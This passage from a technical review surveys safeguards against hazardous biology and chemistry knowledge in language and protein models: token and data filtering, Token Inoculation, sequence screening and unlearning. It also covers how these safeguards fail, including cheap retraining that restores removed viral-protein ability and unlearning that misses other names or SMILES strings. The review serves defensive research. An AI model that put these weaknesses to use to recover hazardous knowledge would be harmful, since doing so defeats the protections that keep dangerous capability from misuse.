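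$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used by the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss}}.$$

For the largest models, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The 7,000-fold figure is uncertain because it seems to require extending the unfiltered trend below the smallest model trained. Training text grew with model size, so the 1.8-billion-parameter model used only roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest one. Token filtering beat document filtering at every size, so the ranking doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

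The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little accuracy in biology and no noticeable accuracy in more distant subjects. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

Token removal also made medical knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford trained the models further on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as much text after token removal as after the unlearning method RMU, which they summarise as tenfold greater robustness. It took three times as much text as RMU after loss masking, and one and a half times as much after document filtering. The gap between removal and masking suggests that masked models had learned something useful from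 the medical tokens they could still read. As models grew, reversing each method took a smaller share of the original training compute, and that share fell fastest for RMU.

Labelling errors reduce these benefits quickly. Rathi and Radford took a classifier with accuracy *a* = 0.89 and flipped its labels at random with probability *r*, which gives a total error rate of

$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

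Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%. Small increases in error did the most harm when the labels were still fairly accurate. Lowering the threshold, which removes more tokens, made up for a poor classifier when the model was large enough, but it also reduced general performance somewhat.

Random labelling errors are a poor model of a tokenization problem. With random errors, a drug name that occurs a thousand times still gets the right label most of the time, but a classifier that doesn't recognise the pieces of the name could miss it every time. In a more relevant experiment, where the errors were systematic, Rathi and Radford trained a strong token classifier on labels from a much weaker one, and it outperformed the weaker one. Document classifiers did not improve in this way. The result suggests that context can correct some consistent mistakes, but the experiment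 did not test names separately.

### Token Inoculation

Filtering a subject out of the training text also takes the knowledge away from people with a legitimate use for it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) instead keep the knowledge and train the model to show it only after a special token. Their method, Token Inoculation, marks sentences and trains the model in two stages.

The first stage continues the pretraining of an existing chat model on 5,000 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and 10,000 Wikipedia documents. A separate model turns each sentence of the papers into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Lee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of sentences containing laboratory keywords and, separately, those of sentences containing clinical keywords. The direction from the clinical average to the laboratory average is the hazard axis, and a sentence's hazard score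 is the cosine similarity between its embedding and this axis. The special token goes before every sentence that scores above 0.15, or 40.5% of the sentences. The model is never trained to produce the token itself.

The second stage uses 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, with the special token placed before each answer. For 500 of these questions, the training data also includes a version without the token, followed by a refusal. About 7,000 ordinary examples help preserve the model's general abilities. The provider leaves the token out when the model is in use, so the model should refuse such questions.

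| Qwen2.5-14B | WMDP biology | General knowledge (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

The score of 17.9% is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the model lost the knowledge. A version trained on chat-style prompts refused 86.3% of the WMDP questions without the token and answered 80.4% correctly with it. Both stages contributed, since the WMDP score fell only to 36.9% without the marks in the first stage. The model also refused some harmless questions. In a test with open-ended answers, it refused 30.1% of general virology questions, compared with 48.2% after refusal training alone.

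Since the mark applies to a whole sentence, no one has to decide whether a piece such as "illin" is hazardous. The method still depends on how the embedding model represents the sentence, and the keywords that define the hazard axis are ordinary laboratory and clinical terms. Lee and colleagues tested the method on biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, so it is unclear how a sentence built around a chemical structure string would score.

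One of their checks shows directly that tokenization can change a safeguard's behaviour. They added the special token's characters to the user's question, first with a tokenizer that reads them as one token and then with one that splits them into five. Qwen2.5-14B refused 88.8% of WMDP questions with the single token and 97.3% with the split version. On general virology, its refusals rose from 38.0% to 77.7%. In Phi-4-14B, the same change lowered virology refusals from 45.2% to 26.5%. The characters were identical, so the split caused these differences. However, training had given the single token a special role that no ordinary chemical name has, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much splitting a name would matter.

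Token Inoculation suits models that stay on the provider's servers, and Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who have the weights from its threat model. They also note that the keyword-based score is approximate, and that changing what counts as hazardous requires marking the text again and retraining the model.

### Does a model need the knowledge to refuse well?

Lee and colleagues think it does. They varied the share of correct answers in the second training stage from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs.

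Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite. After training to refuse medical questions, models with medical tokens removed from their training data refused them about twice as often as unfiltered models, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. But medicine is easier to separate from ordinary requests than hazardous biology is from general virology. Rathi and Radford suggest that their filtered models just learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. In a separate test on models with 61 million parameters, token-filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Both results fit the view that a model can recognise an unfamiliar subject without knowing it, but needs some knowledge of the subject to distinguish between topics within it.

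Chemistry would often require the harder distinction between harmless and hazardous compounds whose names are mostly the same. A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse questions about rare but harmless compounds.

### Medicine as a stand-in for chemistry

Token filtering worked well on medical text, which is full of drug names. This is some evidence that it can handle split names in prose, but a medical filter can also succeed by relying on words that usually surround the names, such as "patient" and "dose". The exams and papers in the tests also mostly use everyday drug names. No one has measured whether the filter would catch the same drugs under their IUPAC names or SMILES strings.

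For a hazard filter, judging which compounds matter is harder than finding their names. In *CHEMDNER*, a competition for software that finds chemical names in text, the best recall was 95.9% for systematic names, 94.3% for trivial names and 89.4% for formulas. Systematic names did best partly because their letter patterns stand out from ordinary words. Judging whether a compound matters can depend on a small part of the string. Aspirin is written as `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, and salicylic acid, an acne treatment, is the same string without the first six characters. No single atom in either string identifies the compound, so a filter would have to label the whole string.

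The sparse autoencoder may also be a weak source of labels for chemical notation. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that autoencoders trained on broad text mostly capture common, generic patterns, and report better results from training on medical text alone. A general autoencoder may have many features for illness and few for the parts of a molecule. Rathi and Radford anticipated this problem for harder subjects and tried a simpler method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents and each token received the label of the text it came from. Classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse, so a developer could label chemical strings without deciding what each piece means.

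Another concern is whether the effect of masking lasts. Marosi and Antal tested loss masking on chemical notation, and their model quickly recovered the digits that close rings in SMILES. Those digits follow strict rules, so the model could work them out from the rest of the string. A drug's medical use doesn't follow from its notation in this way, so masking may last longer for such facts than for the grammar of SMILES.

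## Protein and DNA sequences

Protein sequences use an alphabet of 20 letters, and DNA sequences use four. Neither has spaces or punctuation, which makes it hard to tell whether a given stretch forms a functional unit (*Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Unravel the Mystery of Life*, 2025). Like a SMILES string, and unlike a trivial name, a sequence describes the molecule's chemical structure. A protein's function can depend on letters hundreds of positions apart, because the chain folds and brings distant amino acids into contact.

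Spelling is also an unreliable guide to function. Two proteins can fold into the same shape with fewer than 30% of their letters matching, yet changing one letter sometimes alters what a protein does. Existing safeguards for sequences mostly use database labels or compare sequences with known ones, and neither method involves tokens. Tokenization matters when a language model has to assess the sequence itself.

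### Letters, fixed-length groups and learned pieces

Models trained on sequences use single letters, groups of a fixed length (*k*-mers, where *k* is the number of letters) or pieces learned by BPE as tokens. *NucEL* (Ding, Parker and Wen, 2025) gives typical figures for DNA, and the table adds a toy string as an example.

| Token type | GATTACA becomes | Vocabulary | Tokens per 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
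| Single letters | G A T T A C A | 27, including special and spare tokens | 1,000 |
| Overlapping 6-mers | GATTAC ATTACA | 4,096 | 995 |
| BPE | GAT TACA (for example) | about 5,000–8,000 | 100–500 |

In *DNA Language Models* (2026), BPE works on DNA as it does on words, but starts from just four letters. DNA has no spaces to stop a merge, so a token can cross the edge of a functional unit. *Linguistic Laws Meet Protein Sequences* (2024) found that BPE and two other common tokenizers had trouble keeping protein domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit) whole, and that larger vocabularies made this worse. Ding and colleagues add that BPE can obscure single-letter differences and split similar sequences inconsistently, because one changed letter can move the boundaries of the tokens around it.

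Most protein models use one token per amino acid, according to *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026), which lists ProtGPT2 as an exception that uses BPE. A newer DNA model, *DNACHUNKER* (2026), learns during training where to split a sequence, so its tokens vary with the context.

Comparisons of these choices have produced no overall winner. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 genome models on 100 tasks, such as recognising the stretches of DNA that control genes. It fitted a simple classifier to each unchanged model's activations and scored the result on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eleven pairs of models had the same type of architecture and training data but different tokenizers. In five pairs, BPE and *k*-mers scored within 0.02 of each other, while single letters beat BPE by 0.033 and 0.038 in two others. The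 largest gaps, 0.125 and 0.134, were between BPE and one model's custom vocabulary. These were existing models rather than copies trained for the comparison, so some of the gaps may have other causes.

Vocabulary size also matters, but mostly on particular tasks. In *DNAMotifTokenizer* (2025), shrinking a BPE vocabulary from 4,096 tokens to 1,024 raised the score on one task from 0.60 to 0.71 and barely changed it on five related ones. For proteins, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *PETA* that vocabularies of 50 to 200 tokens generally helped, while those above 800 hurt performance on most tasks. A chatbot's vocabulary is more than a hundred times larger than that, although few of its tokens come from proteins.

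Banerjee, Alvarez-Carreño and Petrov (2026) came closer to a clean test in *LEMON-ZEST* by training protein models from scratch with three tokenizers. The task was to find proteins that share a given protein's fold but have very different sequences. On a measure that rewards correct results near the top of the list, single letters scored 0.036, BPE scored 0.021, and a third tokenizer, built from evolutionarily conserved pieces, scored 0.041. BPE did better than single letters on a measure that considers the whole ranking, and its initial training took less than half as long.

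The tokenizer based on evolution gives similar pieces the same token, so it discards some detail by design. This seems to help in recognising distantly related proteins, and at a larger scale its lead over BPE grew to 0.300 against 0.191. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the lost detail also explains their model's weaker predictions about individual amino acids. A classifier for recognising a family of proteins might benefit from such tokens, but none of these comparisons included a safeguard.

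### Removing viral proteins from the training data

Developers of biological models have mostly used data filtering as their safeguard. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports how well such filtering works and how long it lasts.

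They started with about 50 million protein sequences from UniRef50, a public collection that keeps one representative from each cluster of similar proteins. The filter removed sequences based on their labels from NCBI Taxonomy, a database of organisms. The broadest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones.

| Removed from training | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
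| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 models based on the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model that uses one token per amino acid. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. The researchers then measured three of the models' abilities on viral and non-viral proteins.

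The simplest ability is filling in a hidden amino acid. For a protein of *n* amino acids, the error is

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\!\left(x_i \mid x^{(i)}\right),$$

where *x*ᵢ is the amino acid at position *i* and *x*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the sequence with that position hidden. The next test compares the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements of their effects, using a rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement). The last asks which amino acids far apart in the chain touch in the folded protein.

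The table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins on the first two abilities, for viral proteins only.

| Parameters | Increase in error (nats) | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 nats means the filtered model assigns the correct amino acid about 16% less probability, on a geometric average. The broadest filter raised the largest model's error by a further 0.086 nats. Precision in predicting contacts fell by 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion parameters. On non-viral proteins, the error changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. The filter was therefore selective, but the filtered models could still predict viral proteins to a considerable extent.

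Filtering had more effect on larger models because unfiltered models improve faster with size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models gained only 36% as much as unfiltered models at ranking viral mutations, but 99% as much at ranking non-viral ones. The effect also varied widely among viruses. One family accounted for about 78% of the increase in error at 3 billion parameters, and the performance loss was much smaller for viruses on official control lists than for other viruses that infect humans.

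The effect of filtering did not last when Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the viral proteins they had removed. Average performance on hidden amino acids and on mutations returned to the level of the unfiltered models within about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the original training. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost less than 80 dollars. The further training made performance on non-viral proteins slightly worse.

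Larger models cost more to restore and needed a larger share of their original training tokens. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in text models. Each result for proteins comes from a single training run less than a third as long as ESM-2's. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, so longer training would probably make filtering look more effective. The cost estimate also leaves out the work of finding the removed data, which for proteins is mostly public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

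### Labels and letters instead of tokens

Tokenization did not affect what this filter removed, because the filter relies on a label stored beside the sequence in a database record. Its mistakes come from the records. For example, when Maiwald and colleagues matched official lists of pathogens to the taxonomy, nine entries had no automatic match and one was matched wrongly. These were problems with names, which blocklists of biology terms also have.

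A filter based on labels works only on labeled sequences. A sequence in a web page or chat message usually has no database record attached, so software has to examine the letters of the sequence itself.

Similarity screening does this by comparing a sequence with a database of known ones. The software lines up two sequences, allowing for gaps, and counts the positions where the letters agree:

$$\text{identity} = \frac{\text{matching positions}}{\text{aligned positions}}.$$

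Two stretches that agree at 150 of 200 aligned positions are 75% identical. The software usually also requires the match to cover enough of the sequence. Maiwald and colleagues used this method to find close relatives of viral proteins, requiring at least 30% identity over at least 80% of the length. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) explains that companies that make DNA to order rely on the same principle when they check orders against databases of sequences of concern.

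The comparison uses letters, so changing the tokenizer can't affect the result. The method can recognise only sequences that resemble an entry in its database, so some researchers want screening to consider a sequence's likely function as well. Developers can also combine the method with safeguards for text. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes a guardrail for language models that runs BLAST (a standard similarity search) and a check for long sequences alongside its checks on words and meaning.

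### When a text model reads a raw sequence

A text classifier depends on tokens, and a tokenizer built for ordinary writing can split DNA sequences into arbitrary pieces. *Comparing Reconstruction Attacks on Pretrained Versus Full Fine-tuned Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a simple remedy, putting a space between the letters so that each becomes its own token.

Splitting is probably not the main obstacle, however. In *Lost in Tokenization*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models about the function, pathway and location of proteins, and had another model grade the answers out of 100. GPT-5 averaged 39.8 from the raw sequence and 75.8 from a written description. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.3 and 87.2. Zhuang and colleagues blame tokenization for much of the difficulty, but the descriptions contained much of the answer, because they included what databases record about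 similar proteins. Special tokens for sequences were evidently not enough for Intern-S1, a science model that scored only 43.3 from the sequence alone.

No published study seems to have tested how a general language model's hazard filter treats raw sequences. In the closest study, Ali and colleagues asked five general models to judge 200 protein sequences, half of them safe stand-ins for toxins and half harmless controls. Three models flagged 5% or less of the stand-ins they judged. Another flagged 54% of all the stand-ins, but also 12% of the controls. A classifier built on ESM-2 caught 63% with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

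The models were following a prompt, which differs from a filter that a developer has trained and deployed. ESM-2 was also trained on many millions of proteins, so its advantage may not come from processing sequences one letter at a time. A similarity search caught 23% of the stand-ins, but the test sequences came from different clusters than the training examples, which put the search at a disadvantage.

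The missing answers may be more informative about deployed safeguards. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on 82 of the 100 controls but only 29 of the stand-ins. If every missing verdict counted as a flag, it would have caught 82% of the stand-ins and wrongly flagged 18% of the controls. Something in the system apparently responded to the sequences themselves, but Ali and colleagues did not establish whether the model or a separate filter did so. The experiment also did not vary the tokenizer.

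### Database codes for proteins

Documents often identify a protein by its accession code in UniProt, a public protein database, instead of by its sequence. The spelling of the code carries no information about the protein, so no way of splitting it into tokens could reveal any. Saadi and Wang found cross-identifier binding failure with these codes too. They tested one model on 16,388 human proteins and four others on 1,000 each.

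Four of the five models gave the right gene symbol for 86.4% to 99.5% of the proteins when the prompt contained it, but that requires little more than copying. The protein's full name is a fairer comparison. The same four models gave the right symbol 52% to 67% of the time when given the full name, and almost never when given the code.

Saadi and Wang also repeated their activation patching, copying activations from a prompt with the gene symbol into one with the code. The models had to rank nine possible locations of the protein in the cell. They ranked the correct location first for about 12% of the proteins before the patch, which is close to chance, and for 38% to 63% after it. The patch worked best in the late layers, which in two models meant almost at the output. Saadi and Wang therefore treat the result as evidence that the copied activations are sufficient to produce the answer,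 not as evidence of where the link between code and protein fails.

As with chemical names, a database lookup can make this link without a language model. UniProt records also give the source organism, so a filter could apply the organism label directly.

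## Unlearning and the tokens it was trained on

Unlearning changes the model itself, so it cannot look up unfamiliar identifiers in a database the way a filter can. The developer trains the model on a forget set, in which each compound appears under whatever names the source texts used, and hopes that the model loses the facts along with the wording.

### Lowering the probability of a text

Ordinary training raises the probability of each token in the training text. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, does the reverse on the forget set. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, write its objective token by token:

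$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x).$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the text to forget, and *y*ᵢ is its *i*-th token. Training minimizes this sum, which lowers the probability of each token in the forget text, given the tokens before it. Developers usually add a second term that preserves the model's predictions on the retain set.

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. If it runs for too long, the model can lose its general abilities as well, which researchers call catastrophic collapse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a method of the same name (NPO) to prevent this. NPO adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps only the worse answers, and the forget set supplies them. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal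 Large Language Models* (2025) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where *p*_ref is the probability under the original model and β is a setting. As *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) points out, this loss has a lower bound for any finite β.

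Differentiating the loss shows how NPO slows down. Gradient ascent always weights the gradient of log *p* by 1, while NPO weights it by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). With β = 0.9, NPO's weight is 1 at the start, 0.22 once the text is ten times less probable, and 0.03 once it is a hundred times less probable. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Both methods act on the probability of particular token sequences, and neither formula has a term for the underlying fact. A model can therefore satisfy either formula by becoming unlikely to write the forget text, even if it can still express the same fact in another way.

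### One string, many splits

Even a single name can correspond to several token sequences. If a vocabulary contains "aspirin", "asp" and "irin", a model can write the word with one token or with two. The probability that it writes a string *s* is the sum over every sequence of tokens that spells it:

$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_{t \,\in\, T(s)} \; \prod_{i} p_\theta(t_i \mid t_{<i}, x).$$

*T*(*s*) is the set of all such sequences. A seven-letter word has up to 64 of them, because each of the six gaps between letters can be either cut or left intact. The tokenizer produces only one of these sequences when it processes the forget set, so gradient ascent and NPO directly lower only one term of the sum.

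The other terms can even rise. Suppose that, after some prompt, a model gives the single token "aspirin" a probability of 0.60 and "asp" a probability of 0.02, and that "irin" follows "asp" half the time. The two-token version then has a probability of 0.01. If unlearning lowers the single token to 0.001, the lost 0.599 has to go to other tokens, because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1. If the other tokens all grow in proportion, "asp" rises to about 0.05 and the two-token version to about 0.025.

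| Way of writing the word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 0.600 | 0.001 |
| asp + irin | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Total for the string | 0.610 | 0.026 |

The total still falls by about 96%, so the unlearning mostly works in this example. Real models may do better, because the same weights produce all the splits and a change aimed at one can lower the others, though the objective doesn't guarantee this. Models also rarely write unusual splits unprompted, since their training text contained only the standard ones. The other splits matter mainly when the task calls for different tokens.

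This sum excludes IUPAC names and SMILES strings because they are different strings. Unlearning the word "aspirin" affects the SMILES string `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O` only if the model has linked the two internally.

### Changing activations instead

RMU, the unlearning method published with WMDP, has no token probabilities in its objective. In the original version, CUT, Li and colleagues recorded the model's activations on a short description of a novice in some topic and on a matching description of an expert. Subtracting the second from the first gives a direction *h* that points from expert to novice. The forget loss is

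$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert M(x_f) - \big(M_0(x_f) + c\,h\big)\big\rVert^2,$$

where *M*₀ and *M* are the activations of the original and updated models at one layer, *x*_f is forget text, and *c* sets the size of the push. Only the weights of that layer and the two before it change. As Wu and Zhou (2026) describe it in *Unlearning What Matters*, RMU pushes the activations toward random vectors.

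The later layers should then have trouble producing the fact in any form, since they all work from the altered activations. The WMDP results fit this. CUT brought accuracy on lettered answers close to chance, although its forget set consisted of biology papers. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the right answer from the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing.

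But the model still receives the forget set as tokens, and RMU trains it to change its activations on text like the forget set. If a question identifies a compound in a way the forget set never does, it may produce activations that the training did not change. RMU should therefore depend less on the answer's tokens than gradient ascent does, but it could depend just as much on the question's tokens.

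RMU also does well when only the wording of a question changes. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) tested several methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They asked each question in several paraphrases, had another model grade the answers, and counted the worst case. Their overall score is the percentage of target knowledge lost minus the percentage lost of the knowledge meant to be kept. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU scored 85.9, NPO 43.0, and gradient ascent with a retain term 22.4. They say RMU did much better than in earlier studies because they tuned every method thoroughly. The paraphrases kept the invented authors' names, so the test covered changes in wording but not in identifiers.

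### The same answer in other tokens

Form-dependent bias is the tendency of unlearning to work better on the wording it was trained on than on other wordings. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) introduced the term in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* and built a benchmark called ORT to measure it. ORT covers facts about 200 well-known people, which the models had learned in ordinary training. The researchers made the models unlearn these facts and then measured the probability of the correct answer in four question formats.

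Ordinary and fill-in-the-blank questions require the answer in its usual tokens, while multiple-choice questions require a letter. The fourth format covers the same facts as the ordinary questions but requires the answer in other tokens. The table shows how much gradient ascent reduced the probability of the correct answer, relative to its starting value.

| Format | Llama 3, forget set | Llama 3, retain set | Mistral, forget set | Mistral, retain set |
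|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 42.5% | 8.4% | 42.5% | 16.1% |
| Fill in the blank | 49.0% | 21.0% | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| Multiple choice | 20.0% | 8.4% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Answer in other tokens | 14.6% | 4.2% | 54.8% | 41.5% |

On Llama 3, the reduction was about 42% for ordinary questions but only 15% when the same answers were expressed in other tokens. For NPO, the figures were 47% and 17%. Ye and colleagues conclude that these methods may suppress surface tokens without removing the knowledge behind them.

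The Mistral results seem to contradict this, since gradient ascent reduced answers in other tokens by 55%, more than in any other format. But answers in this format on the retain set also fell by almost 42%, so most of the effect was general damage. Mistral was also poor at this format before unlearning, giving the correct answer an average probability of 27%, compared with 64% for ordinary questions, so unlearning may have just disrupted an ability that was already fragile.

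Subtracting the retain-set loss from the forget-set loss gives a rough measure of how selective the unlearning was. On both models, most of this selectivity disappears when the answers are in other tokens. With gradient ascent, the difference falls from 34 percentage points on ordinary questions to 10 on answers in other tokens for Llama 3, and from 26 to 13 for Mistral. With NPO, it falls from 40 to 12 for Llama 3 and from 26 to 8 for Mistral.

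ORT does not fully isolate the effect of tokenization. Answering in unusual tokens makes the task harder as well as changing the split, and the retain set corrects for the added difficulty only approximately. The benchmark also changes the tokens of the answer but not those of the person's name in the question. For chemical safeguards, questions that identify the compound differently are the more pressing case.

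The multiple-choice percentages understate the loss of knowledge, because a model that knows nothing still gives the right letter some probability by chance. Wu and Zhou found a much larger effect on such questions. In their tests on WMDP biology, NPO lowered the accuracy of a Llama 2 model from 64.1% to 34.7%, slightly further than RMU's 36.3%, and did less damage to general knowledge. A method that works on token sequences can evidently affect answers given as letters. This doesn't directly conflict with Ye and colleagues' result, because they measured probabilities for facts about individual people, while Wu and Zhou measured accuracy on a whole field of knowledge. ORT did not include RMU.

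Question format also affects methods based on refusal. Ye and colleagues trained Llama 3 to decline questions about the 200 people. This cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% on ordinary questions, the format used in training, but by less than 6% on multiple-choice questions. It also cut answers to ordinary questions on the retain set by 48%, partly because the model had started to refuse questions about other people.

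Ye and colleagues target the person instead of the text. They average the activations at the last token of a person's name over five sentences, then adjust one weight matrix so that this activation produces another person's representation. The model then answers with facts about the second person. On Llama 3, this reduced answers to ordinary questions by 71% and answers in other tokens by 29%, and no format on the retain set lost more than 8% in either model. The method reduces form-dependent bias but doesn't remove it. A chemical version would presumably need a separate adjustment for each identifier, since "aspirin" and "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid" end in different tokens and may produce quite different activations.

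### Editing a drug's use under one identifier

Saadi and Wang came closer to the chemical question by testing knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model. They replaced a drug's real use with a false one, as if teaching the model that aspirin treats glaucoma. Each edit used only the drug's trivial name. They then checked whether the model also gave the false use when they identified the drug by its SMILES string.

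Saadi and Wang tested four models and two editing methods. ROME ties a new fact to a given subject by calculating a change to one weight matrix. Fine-tuning adjusts the same kind of matrix through 25 small training steps. They tested each model on 351 to 390 drugs whose real use it could already give from the name, and restored the original weights after each edit.

An edit can also make the model give the false use for drugs that have nothing to do with it. Saadi and Wang measured this leakage and subtracted it:

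$$T_{\text{specific}} = T_{\text{SMILES}} - T_{\text{leak}}.$$

| Model | Method | False use from name | From SMILES | For other drugs (leakage) | Specific transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | ROME | 52.2% | 22.1% | 19.8% | +2.3 |
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | Fine-tuning | 26.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 17.9% | 4.4% | 4.9% | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fine-tuning | 29.0% | 11.5% | 8.0% | +3.5 |
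| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 47.9% | 4.0% | 7.4% | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 34.5% | 5.4% | 7.3% | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ROME | 44.2% | 21.1% | 8.1% | +13.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 38.3% | 12.6% | 11.4% | +1.2 |

In six of the eight configurations, the edit did not reliably carry over to SMILES. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-14B with fine-tuning, where the transfer was small, and Llama-3.1-8B with ROME, where it was substantial. The subtraction matters because the edited ChemDFM model in the first row gave the false use for 22% of the SMILES strings, but did so almost as often for unrelated drugs.

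Many edits failed even under the trivial name, so Saadi and Wang repeated the analysis with only the edits that had succeeded. The same two configurations stood out, and transfer in Llama-3.1-8B with ROME rose to 26 percentage points. Putting the trivial name beside the SMILES string usually brought the false use back. ChemDFM-v2.0 edited with ROME, for example, then gave the false use for 45.5% of the drugs.

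These editing results are only indirect evidence about unlearning. The experiment measured whether a newly installed answer appeared, whereas a test of unlearning would measure whether a suppressed answer survives under another identifier. The models in ChemIDBench could rarely give a drug's real use from SMILES in the first place, so unlearning that use under the trivial name would have left little to recover through SMILES. Unlearning also usually covers a whole subject using thousands of passages, while each of these edits changed one fact in one layer.

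In a model that reads SMILES well, the effect of unlearning a fact under a trivial name would depend on how the model stores the fact. If the model identifies the string as aspirin and then retrieves what it has stored about aspirin, unlearning under the trivial name should block access from both the name and the string. If it learned the fact separately from documents that use SMILES, that second copy could survive. The editing results can't distinguish these cases, because they come from models that mostly couldn't get from the string to the fact in either way.

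None of these studies unlearned chemical knowledge under one identifier and tested it under another, and there may be no published study that has. A researcher could avoid the problem of weak recall by first teaching a model invented facts about harmless compounds under both the trivial name and SMILES, then unlearning them under only one. Training on invented facts is already standard in unlearning research.

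### Varied wording and the order of training

How a model learns a fact affects how easily that fact can be unlearned. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) trained models on facts about invented people, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. They then tried to unlearn some of the facts, either by gradient ascent or by training a copy of the model on those facts and subtracting the resulting change in weights.

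The study measured how much performance on the target facts fell compared with performance on the facts to keep, using wordings absent from both training and unlearning. Models trained on paraphrases reportedly did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons, plausibly because varied wording leads a model to store a fact in a single, more general form, which is easier to remove than several separate phrasings.

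Using several new wordings of each fact in the forget set, rather than one, also helped. Among 16 pairs of runs that differed only in this respect, several wordings did better on the study's normalised score in 13 pairs and worse in one. For chemistry, this suggests including each compound's trivial name, IUPAC name and SMILES string in the forget set. However, the study did not test alternative names. A paraphrase of "Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father" keeps both names, and no one in the study appeared under a second identifier.

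Wu and colleagues found that facts were much harder to remove when they shared a passage with facts the model should keep. On the normalised score, 0.5 means that the model loses target and retained knowledge at the same rate. When each passage was a short biography and the forget set covered only some of its facts, most scores were close to 0.5. Writing the same biographies as lists of separate sentences raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14. Chemistry papers often discuss many compounds in one paragraph, so this problem could be common in them. The study used fine-tuned models with two to eight billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the findings hold for knowledge from pretraining.

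The order in which a model learned its training data also affects unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same models on the same four datasets in different orders, then unlearned one dataset the same way in each copy. Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned the target data last, and the effect on accuracy in mathematics varied by more than 20% between orders. The order also influenced whether the lost probability moved to paraphrases of the forgotten text or to different ideas. If unlearning carries over to other identifiers in one model, a developer therefore can't assume that it will in another.

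### Choosing which tokens to unlearn

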